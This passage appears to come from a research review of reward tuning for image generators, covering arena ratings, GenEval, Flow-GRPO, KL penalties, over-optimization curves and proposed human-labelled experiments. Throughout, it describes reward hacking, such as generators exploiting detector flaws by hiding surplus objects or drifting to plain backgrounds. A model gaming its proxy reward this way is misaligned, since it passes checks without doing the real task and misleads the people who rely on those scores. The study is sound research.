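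More recent prompts are longer still. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sampled about 10,000 prompts that users had submitted in early 2026 to Arena (also called LMArena), a site where people vote on generated images. Their median length was 393 characters, about 12 times that of the benchmark prompts. A language model turned the typical prompt into 17 yes/no questions about its content. Real prompts therefore have at least as many checkable parts as benchmark prompts, but many of the questions concern style, lighting or written text, which GenEval's detector can't check.

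Users also leave many details out of their prompts. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 Arena prompts by how much freedom they leave the image generator. About 31% of the prompts, such as "top down pixel trader space ship with no background", were closed to additions. Another 24%, such as "cat in red moccasins", were open, and the rest fell in between. The researchers had already removed very short prompts, so the open share among all prompts is probably higher. Someone who submits an open prompt expects the model to supply a setting, but a detector reward doesn't score the setting. Flow-GRPO tends to draw objects apart on plain backgrounds, so it could lose votes on such prompts even when every requested object is there.

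### How an arena turns votes into ratings

An arena shows a user two images for one prompt and hides which generators made them. The user picks one or declares a tie. As *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) explains, the site then combines the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each generator a single rating. On the usual scale, a generator with rating $R_A$ beats one with rating $R_B$ with probability

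$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

The fitted ratings are the ones that make the observed votes most probable. For a gap of 69 points, $10^{-69/400}$ is 0.67, so the higher-rated generator should win $1/1.67$, or 60%, of the votes. The ratings can be used to compare two generators that no user has seen side by side if both have faced some of the same opponents.

A single rating averages over every kind of prompt, so it can hide a compositional gain. Suppose a fifth of users' prompts ask for a particular arrangement of objects, and the tuned model wins 80% of the votes on those. On all other prompts it wins 45%, because its pictures are plainer. Overall it wins $0.2 \times 0.80 + 0.8 \times 0.45$, or 52%, of the votes, a lead of about 14 Elo points.

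### What a vote mixes together

A voter can weigh correctness, beauty, style and realism however they like, and the site records only the choice. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, show that an irrelevant quality can affect people's rankings. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, all described as AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. Asking about "image fidelity/quality" instead of aesthetic preference weakened the effect but did not remove it.

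They then simulated an arena with these rankings. When they matched the more attractive generated faces against the less attractive real ones, the generated faces led by about 124 points. In the reverse match, the real faces led by only about 12. The simulation used only faces, selected to differ in attractiveness, so it overstates the likely effect on a full leaderboard. Still, a generator could gain rating points by drawing prettier people without following prompts any better.

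Accuracy and votes can also move in opposite directions. Ban, Xie and colleagues compared two tuned versions of SD3.5-M that differed in how the reward measured beauty. An AI judge found one version more faithful to the prompt in 60% of comparisons but preferred it overall in only 48%. The researchers extracted the faithfulness verdicts by searching the judge's written reasoning for keywords, which failed for 30–40% of judgments. The opposite happened when Ban, Hsu and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone. An AI judge rated its images at least as attractive as the base model's, but less and less faithful to the prompt as training went on.

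Text arenas can partly correct for style. *RSI Arena* (2026) estimates how much voters favour longer and more heavily formatted answers, and adjusts its ratings to match. An image arena could adjust for measurable features such as brightness or the presence of a face, but listing everything that makes a picture appealing would be hard.

### Tuning on votes and checklists together

Ban, Hsu and colleagues tried to improve votes and accuracy together. They tuned FLUX.2-dev, a strong open generator, with a reward that has four components:

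- A preference score comes from a model trained on about 5 million pairs of Arena votes, which cover images from more than 100 generators.
- A presence score is the share of yes/no questions about the requested content that a vision-language model answers with "yes". If an object is missing, every question about its colour or position counts as "no".
- A constraint score penalises additions the user did not want. It applies only to prompts that are closed to additions.
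- A veto responds to reward hacking that the researchers had observed. An audit of 205 failures from an earlier run found two recurring habits, which were adding garbled text and drifting towards photorealism when the prompt named another style.

Training puts the preference, presence and constraint scores on a common scale and adds them with equal weight. The veto sets any positive preference score to zero but never adds to the reward. For example, an image that scores 1.2 for preference, 0.3 for presence and −0.5 for constraints has a total of 1.0. If the veto detects garbled text, the preference score drops to zero and the total becomes −0.2. When the researchers instead rewarded images for avoiding such flaws, the tuned model's win rate fell from 63% to 53%.

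Two AI judges compared each tuned version of FLUX.2-dev with the base model on 1,000 Arena prompts to test what each component adds. The table shows how often the tuned model won. The preference score came from either the Arena votes or PickScore.

| Reward | Arena votes, Gemini judge | Arena votes, GPT-5.4 judge | PickScore, Gemini judge | PickScore, GPT-5.4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
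| Preference and presence | 58.9% | 55.7% | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| Plus constraints on every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% | 52.0% | 49.9% |
| Plus constraints on closed prompts only | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 61.1% |
| Same, with the veto | 63.5% | 56.7% | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| Average of the last two models' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% | 62.6% | 62.3% |

Adding the presence score to the preference score raised the win rate in all four columns, by 2 to 14 points. A model tuned on the presence score alone won only 37% of comparisons under either judge, and its images lost detail and the requested style. Rewarding faithfulness therefore improved the judges' overall verdict only when combined with a reward for appeal. The veto by itself made no clear difference.

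These win rates are probably a little high, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best of five checkpoints. Each setting also had only one training run. The Gemini judge is not fully independent, since other Gemini models wrote the questions used to compute the presence and constraint scores.

The researchers also tested a recipe released with *DiffusionNFT*, which trains in five stages and adds the GenEval reward in one of them. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the base model when Gemini was the judge and 40% when GPT-5.4 was. This is a rare test on real prompts of a generator trained partly on GenEval, but training also used four other automatic rewards, so the result can't be attributed to GenEval.

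### What happened in the live arena

Ban, Hsu and colleagues then entered their models in the public arena, where people voted without knowing which model made each image. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1133 to 1202, the 69-point gain in the worked example above. If the published margins of 14 and 13 points are independent 95% intervals, the 95% interval for the gain is about 50 to 88 points, or an expected win rate of 57% to 62% against the base model. They also tuned Ideogram-4, another strong open generator, without the veto but with an extra reward for writing requested text correctly. It gained about 20 points, for an expected win rate of 53%.

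This is good evidence that the whole recipe pleases Arena's voters. However, the training prompts, the final ratings and the votes behind the preference score used as a reward all came from Arena, and all six researchers are affiliated with the company that runs it. This overlap is less serious than Flow-GRPO's because people cast new votes in the final test, so exploiting a neural network's mistakes would not be enough to raise the rating. The tuned model could still have learned the tastes of this group of voters, including any taste for attractive faces.

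Some of the results do not depend on Arena's votes. The versions trained with PickScore also beat the base model, and the best Arena-trained version won 60% of comparisons on 791 prompts from outside the site, though AI judges made those comparisons. The live ratings cover only the composed reward, so they can't show how much the presence score contributed to people's votes.

### Other before-and-after comparisons

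The closest human evidence on that point comes from Ban, Xie and colleagues, who tuned SD3.5-M on PickScore and a presence checklist. People chose between two images for the same Arena prompt and could not call a tie. They preferred the tuned model to the base model in 425 of 760 votes (55.9%), and to a version tuned on PickScore alone in 154 of 274 (56.2%). If the votes are independent, the 95% intervals are about 52% to 59% and 50% to 62%, so adding the checklist probably helped.

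The comparison with the base model is less certain than its interval suggests. The researchers collected 496 of the 760 votes in a follow-up, after the original result was close to even. The two rounds used at most 600 prompts, so some image pairs received more than one vote. The checklist also covers far more than composition, and voters gave only an overall verdict, so we can't tell whether they chose the tuned model's images for their accuracy or their looks.

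In *Alchemist*, Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) collected those verdicts separately. They fine-tuned five versions of Stable Diffusion on 3,350 selected images, then had three experts compare each tuned model with its base model on 500 benchmark prompts. The table shows the share of comparisons that the tuned model won.

| Question | SD3.5-M | SD3.5-large |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | 51% | 49% |
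| Beauty | 57% | 62% |
| Richness of detail | 67% | 72% |
| Freedom from defects | 50% | 41% |

A single vote on overall quality could easily have favored SD3.5-large, although it followed prompts no better and had more visible defects. The study used ordinary fine-tuning with no compositional reward, so its design would work well for the missing test, but its results are not evidence about GenEval tuning.

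Most published arena results compare different generators instead. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) places its model third in a contest with five commercial generators, and *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports ratings from its developers' own arena. Generators from different developers differ in size, training data and text encoder as well as in tuning, so their ratings can't isolate the effect of tuning. Some entries also rewrite the prompt before generating an image. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) handles this well by rating each pairing of a generator and a rewriting method separately, and by running another comparison in which all generators receive the same prompts.

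Comparisons between generators show that votes track faithfulness to the prompt only loosely. Ban, Xie and colleagues scored 11 commercial systems on 310 long, demanding Arena prompts. Recraft V4 came fourth for faithfulness but 29th on the public leaderboard, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 came tenth for faithfulness and 15th on the leaderboard. Across the 11 systems, the rank correlation is about 0.65, so leaderboard rank predicts faithfulness moderately well, with some large errors. The paper's conclusion that it fails to predict faithfulness is too strong.

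### Why preference models on DrawBench are weak substitutes

Many papers on tuning have no human votes and instead report PickScore or ImageReward on DrawBench, as Liu and colleagues did for their models with and without a KL penalty. DrawBench is a fixed set of test prompts, not a sample of what users type. PickScore's training data also came from people who clicked the image they personally preferred, while ImageReward's annotators were asked to consider match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness.

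Both scorers have measurable biases. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and found that attractiveness had the strongest correlation with PickScore, at 0.64, compared with 0.30 for ImageReward. Su and colleagues found that PickScore is also close to chance at judging whether an object is on the left or the right, so it would miss most of what Flow-GRPO improved.

PickScore and ImageReward become even less reliable when they serve as the reward. In the vote by Ban, Xie and colleagues, people preferred the model tuned on PickScore and the checklist to one tuned on ImageReward in 213 of 223 comparisons. An AI judge chose even the untuned base model over the ImageReward version about two-thirds of the time. A model tuned only on GenEval was not trained to raise these scores, so a large drop in either is still a useful warning. But a steady score is weak evidence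 that users would like its images as much as before.

### The missing test

A brief search found no study in which people compared a GenEval-tuned generator with its base model on real users' prompts, voting separately on how well the images matched the prompt and how appealing they looked. Such a study could use SD3.5-M, the Flow-GRPO checkpoint and large sets of user prompts, all of which are public.

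Both models should receive the same prompts, seeds and settings. The prompts should be a random sample of what users submitted, including short ones. Before generating any images, the researchers should sort the prompts by compositional demand, meaning how many counts, positions and attributes of particular objects each prompt specifies. Length is a poor measure of this, because a long prompt may describe a single portrait in detail. Three bands would be enough, for prompts with no such requirements, those with one or two, and those with more.

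Separate groups of people should judge how well the images match the prompt and how appealing they are. The first group would mark statements about each image as true or false, as Bhatnagar's labellers did, so that an image's appeal has less influence on their answers. The second would choose the more appealing of the two images without seeing the prompt. A third group could cast ordinary arena votes, which would show how users weigh match against appeal.

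| Match | Appeal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model leads, most on demanding prompts | Even | The compositional gain extends to real use at no visible cost |
| Tuned model leads on demanding prompts | Base model leads in every band | Tuning helps some users and makes pictures worse for the rest |
| Even in every band | Tuned model leads | Tuning changed the style, and the benchmark gain did not transfer |
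| Even in every band | Even | The benchmark gain makes no visible difference to these users |

Detecting a 55% win rate with 80% power takes about 780 votes, not counting ties, ideally each on a different prompt. Appeal votes for three bands would need about 2,350 prompts and take about 12 hours at the 18 seconds per judgment that Otani and colleagues recorded. Checking the match statements would take longer, since a typical Arena prompt produces 17 per image, but labellers could check only those about counts, positions and attributes. Demanding prompts may be rare in a random sample, so the researchers might have to draw extra ones for that band and weight the results by how often users submit them.

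## Following human-judged accuracy as the reward rises

The tests so far compare a finished model with its base model, so they can't show whether accuracy rose throughout training or peaked early and then fell while the reward kept rising. To find out, a developer has to save checkpoints during training and have people judge images from each one.

### Goodhart's law

*Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes Goodhart's law, Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In reward tuning, the regularity is that images with high scores usually match their prompts, and the pressure comes from training the generator to raise its scores. As a result, high scores may stop indicating that images match their prompts.

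Training raises the proxy score, which for Flow-GRPO comes from GenEval's detector. The reference score measures the actual goal, here human-judged accuracy. Over-optimization begins when further training raises the proxy score but lowers the reference score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is very far from the goal. A scorer that is slightly wrong about many images is less dangerous than one that gives very high scores to a few terrible images.

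*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of reward hacking, under which a proxy is hackable if a model that maximizes it can end up worse than the base model on the true goal. Bhatnagar's human labels showed that the released Flow-GRPO checkpoint is clearly not worse than the base model in accuracy. An earlier checkpoint could have been more accurate still, but nobody has published human labels for one.

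### Noise, unfamiliar images and particular flaws

A proxy can diverge from accuracy in several ways. The mildest is selection on noise, where keeping the high-scoring images also keeps some that passed by chance. Suppose the prompt is "four cups" and an image shows five. If the detector's confidence in one cup happens to be 0.89, just under the threshold used for counting prompts, the detector counts four and the image passes.

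If a score is the true match $X$ plus independent noise $Z$ that averages zero, and both are normally distributed, the expected match at score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average match. If the noise has half the variance of the match, each extra point of score brings two-thirds of a point of real improvement. The proxy then exaggerates the gain, but accuracy never falls.

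Optimization can also lead a generator to produce images unlike those used to check the scorer. Bhatnagar's judges could not reliably count above five. Suppose a base model usually draws three or four cups when the prompt asks for seven. A judge like his would correctly reject those images and agree with people almost every time. Tuning would then move the model towards drawing six, seven or eight cups, where the judge is unreliable, so its earlier agreement with people would no longer be evidence of its accuracy.

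Finally, a model can exploit a flaw in the detector while still producing ordinary-looking images. For example, a model that tends to draw four cups when prompted for "three cups" could learn to place the fourth in front of another, so that the detector merges the two into one box and counts three.

The remedy depends on why the scores are wrong. Averaging several scorers reduces noise, but it doesn't correct a flaw they all share. Fixing a known flaw requires a better scoring rule, and scores for unfamiliar images need to be checked again against human judgments.

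### Curves from language models

To measure over-optimization, researchers plot both scores against the distance between the tuned and base models, usually the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$ selection, where a scorer picks the best of $n$ samples, this distance is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

That is 1.20 for $n = 8$, 3.86 for $n = 128$ and about 10 for $n = 60{,}000$.

The best-known curves come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who studied language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels and served as proxies. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the reference score followed

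$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$\alpha$ sets how fast the reference score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-$n$ selection reaches a peak reference score of 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 samples. The score is 0.86 with eight samples, and by 60,000 samples it has fallen from its peak to 1.16.

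Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They also found that more training data for the proxy reduced over-optimization. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ selection for a similar improvement, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimization under both methods.

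Later work extended these results to other language-model settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the permitted distance. By that formula, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 41%. The result does not apply directly to GenEval, whose detector was not trained on preference comparisons.

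### Why image generators need a different axis

A brief search found no published over-optimization curve fitted to an image generator. One obstacle is the distance itself. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that the KL divergence between two diffusion models' images has no closed form, though a sum over the generation steps gives an upper bound. For Flow-GRPO, each step contributes

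$$\Delta t\,\frac{\big(2t + (1-t)\,\sigma_t^2\big)^2}{8\,t^2\,\sigma_t^2}\;\lVert v_{\text{tuned}} - v_{\text{base}} \rVert^2$$

where $\Delta t$ is the size of the step and $\sigma_t$ is the noise that the developers add during training. Because $\sigma_t$ appears in the formula, the same two models are different distances apart at different noise levels. As the noise approaches zero, as in the usual deterministic sampler, the distance becomes infinite. Distances from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same noise and steps.

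Liu and colleagues tuned the penalty's weight so that the divergence stayed small and nearly constant during training. On a plot against distance, most of the rise from 0.63 to 0.95 could therefore fall within a narrow range, so the number of training images is a more useful horizontal axis for such a run.

The best-of-$n$ formula also assumes that no two images tie, but GenEval marks each image only as pass or fail, so ties are common. Selection can do no better than to keep only the passing images, in their original proportions. If a share $p$ of the base model's images pass, the distance is then $\log(1/p)$, or 1.83 for a position prompt that succeeds 16% of the time. In principle, a model could move only that far and score perfectly on that prompt. Moving further would change the images without improving the score.

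### Two runs with the same score

Flow-GRPO's runs with and without a KL penalty show how much can change while the score stays the same. Liu and colleagues measured image quality and predicted preference on DrawBench prompts:

| Measure | SD3.5-M | Tuned with penalty | Tuned without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 4.07 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.39 | 5.25 | 4.93 |
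| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.37 | 21.16 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.51 | 2.94 |

Without the penalty, all five measures other than GenEval fell below the base model's. The text-rendering runs followed the same pattern. Removing the penalty changed text accuracy only from 0.92 to 0.93 but lowered the DeQA score from 4.06 to 3.66.

Zhang and Liu later examined the images from the unpenalized GenEval checkpoint. The model draws objects in a form the detector recognizes, as with the purple bear, but it puts everything on the same pale background, and different seeds produce nearly identical compositions. Its success rate fell by more than 10 points on ten of the 553 prompts, compared with one prompt for the penalized model. For "a white sandwich", the base model passed 28% of the time, the penalized model 84% and the unpenalized model 3%. These losses hardly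 affect the average, which under the strict rule is 0.92 without the penalty and 0.91 with it.

The proxy can't separate the runs because it gives the same mark to every image that passes. An equation that He and colleagues use shows what the penalty adds. If training fully optimizes a reward $\tilde R$ with a penalty of weight $\beta$, the probability of an image $x$ becomes

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(\tilde R(x)/\beta\big)$$

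With the penalty, the ideal tuned model preserves the base model's relative probabilities for images with the same reward. Suppose that 95% of the base model's passing images for a prompt show ordinary scenes and 5% show objects on a pale background. The ideal tuned model keeps that ratio. Without the penalty, a model that draws objects only on pale backgrounds scores just as well, so the reward does not prevent drift toward them.

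The proxy score is sometimes lower when training goes wrong. When Wang and Yu repeated the comparison, they got 0.95 without the penalty and 0.97 with it. They report that runs without the penalty degraded badly or collapsed, but a developer who looked only at the final scores would have seen a two-point gap.

The results also bear on whether a KL penalty offers any benefit over stopping early. Gao and colleagues found that it did not for language models, where the reference score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Liu and colleagues concluded that it did, because their penalized run reached the full reward while keeping image quality, though it took longer to train. The evidence favours the penalty for image quality, but it does not show which run people would find more accurate,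 because Bhatnagar's labels cover only the penalized checkpoint.

### Different rewards, different side effects

The study of reward hacking from January 2026, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, followed automatic scores throughout training. The researchers tuned Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps under each of four rewards:

- HPS, which predicts human preference
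- Grounding DINO, an object detector
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Each reward mainly raised the measures related to it. Training on the detector or on ORM lowered the preference, aesthetic and DeQA scores, and the images became simpler and centred on the objects. Training on HPS produced oversaturated colours and worse composition, and its metrics began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. The combined reward gave steadier but smaller improvements. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards.

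Deformed or duplicated objects appeared under every reward. To test whether scorers penalize them, the researchers assembled 202 image pairs, each with one clean image and one that people had identified as deformed.

| Scorer | Prefers clean image | Tie | Prefers deformed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
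| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

The detector scored both images equally in 71% of the pairs, so rewarding its score does little to improve an object's form once the object is recognisable. DeQA did no better than chance. Its large drop in the unpenalized Flow-GRPO run is still a warning, but the penalized run's steady score doesn't rule out deformed objects.

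The researchers' own reward, ArtifactReward, is a vision-language model with an instruction refined on about 200 images. Its result on the test pairs may be inflated if those images overlap with them. Adding ArtifactReward to the detector reward raised the smaller Janus-Pro's realism score on the WISE benchmark, as judged by GPT-4o, from 0.41 to 0.56.

On the same benchmark, however, training the smaller model on the detector alone raised realism above the base model's 0.36, so by the strict definition its scores don't show reward hacking. The larger model's realism did fall, from 0.55 to 0.52. No people rated the benchmark images, so the study shows that automatic scores diverge during training, but not how human-judged accuracy changed.

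### A penalty for suspicious images

GARDO is designed to keep the speed of unpenalized training without its side effects. For each image, it compares the proxy's ranking within the batch with the average ranking from two other models, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. The KL penalty applies only to the roughly 10% of images that the proxy ranks much higher than the other two do. GARDO also periodically replaces the base model in the penalty with a recent copy of the tuned model, and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the others in their group.

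He and colleagues tuned SD3.5-M on GenEval for 2,000 steps with each method:

| Training | GenEval | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.83 | 5.07 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 0.73 | 4.80 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 0.97 | 5.15 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.09 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

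(The run with a penalty on every image also omitted the division by the group's standard deviation.)

GARDO reached the full GenEval score in the same number of steps as unpenalized training and avoided most of the damage. The paper calls all the measures to the right of GenEval unseen, but Aesthetic Score and ImageReward help decide which images to penalize, and the method rewards diversity directly. PickScore and HPSv3 are fairer tests. GARDO ended slightly below the base model on both, although it avoided about 86% of the HPSv3 drop seen in unpenalized training. Training with the ordinary penalty scored better on both but had reached only 0.81 on GenEval. Flow-GRPO's penalized run shows that the ordinary penalty can reach 0.95 with longer training, so GARDO's clearest advantage is speed.

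A second experiment tuned the model on prompts for one to nine objects and tested it on ten. Accuracy on ten objects rose from 1% to 28% without a penalty and to 38% with GARDO, though both tuned models scored 77% on the counts used in training. Equal proxy scores thus hid a difference in how well the models handled a new count, as well as in quality. But automatic scorers are least reliable on large, crowded counts, so human raters should check that difference.

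### Is compositional tuning a good testbed?

Compositional prompts make over-optimization unusually easy to study with human judges. Whether an image shows three cups is usually a matter of fact that a person can check in seconds. Bhatnagar's labellers agreed on most images even before he wrote rules for the disputed cases. Researchers could therefore use human labels where the language-model experiments used a reward model to stand in for people. The proxy and reference scores would also be on the same scale, since both can be the percentage of images that pass. The detector's flaws are well documented, so researchers know which kinds of exploitation to look for.

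The main objection to such a testbed is that it may measure the wrong thing. The unpenalized run damaged image quality and variety, which a check of counts and colours would miss. Labellers can't check appeal against a correct answer, and ambiguous words such as "bear" or "kite" make even accuracy depend on interpretation. The proxy may also be too good to show much about how over-optimization begins, if human-judged accuracy rises with the reward until both level off. These are reasons to measure appeal separately and to include an unpenalized run, where a decline is more likely. Even then, the results might not apply to rewards for qualities that people can't readily check.

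### An experiment with saved checkpoints

The experiment would tune SD3.5-M on Flow-GRPO's GenEval reward four times, twice with the usual penalty and twice without it. Training should continue well after the score levels off, since a decline may start only then. Seven checkpoints from each run, plus the base model, would give 29 sets of images.

- **Images:** Every checkpoint draws one image for each of 400 new prompts, with the same seed for a given prompt. A further eight images for some of the prompts measure variety.
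- **Scorers:** The training detector, a detector with different weights and two VQA judges from different families score every image. DeQA and ImageReward track quality.
- **Accuracy labels:** Three people mark each requirement as true, false or disputed. The report gives accuracy with disputed cases counted both ways.
- **Appeal labels:** Other people choose between a checkpoint's image and the base model's without seeing the prompt, and mark deformed objects.

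Labellers should see images from all checkpoints in mixed order. If they worked through the checkpoints in sequence, a gradual change in their standards could look like an effect of training.

The accuracy labels require 34,800 judgments, or about 174 hours at 18 seconds each. At an accuracy of 80%, each checkpoint's score has a standard error of 2 points. If the samples were independent, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points between two checkpoints from one run. Using the same prompts throughout should make smaller differences detectable, but detecting a small decline would need extra labels for the late checkpoints.

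The analysis should plot every score against both the number of training images and the distance at a fixed noise level. Researchers can use half the prompts to find the checkpoint with the highest human-judged accuracy and the other half to compare it with the final checkpoint, so that they don't mistake a checkpoint that scored well by chance for a real peak. They can also use the labels to measure how often the detector passes wrong images at each stage. If that rate climbs, people can sort those images by type of error to see whether the model has learned a particular way to fool the detector, such as hiding surplus cups.

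A pilot could scale the strength of the released adapters instead of training new models. When Zhang and Liu did this with one adapter in quarter steps, success on position prompts rose from 16% to 33%, 59%, 86% and 94%. Scaling both public checkpoints this way would give nine sets of images, including the base model's, which would take about 54 hours to label. The labels would show whether human-judged accuracy rises with the detector's score all the way to each released checkpoint, although the scaled models don't retrace the actual course of training.
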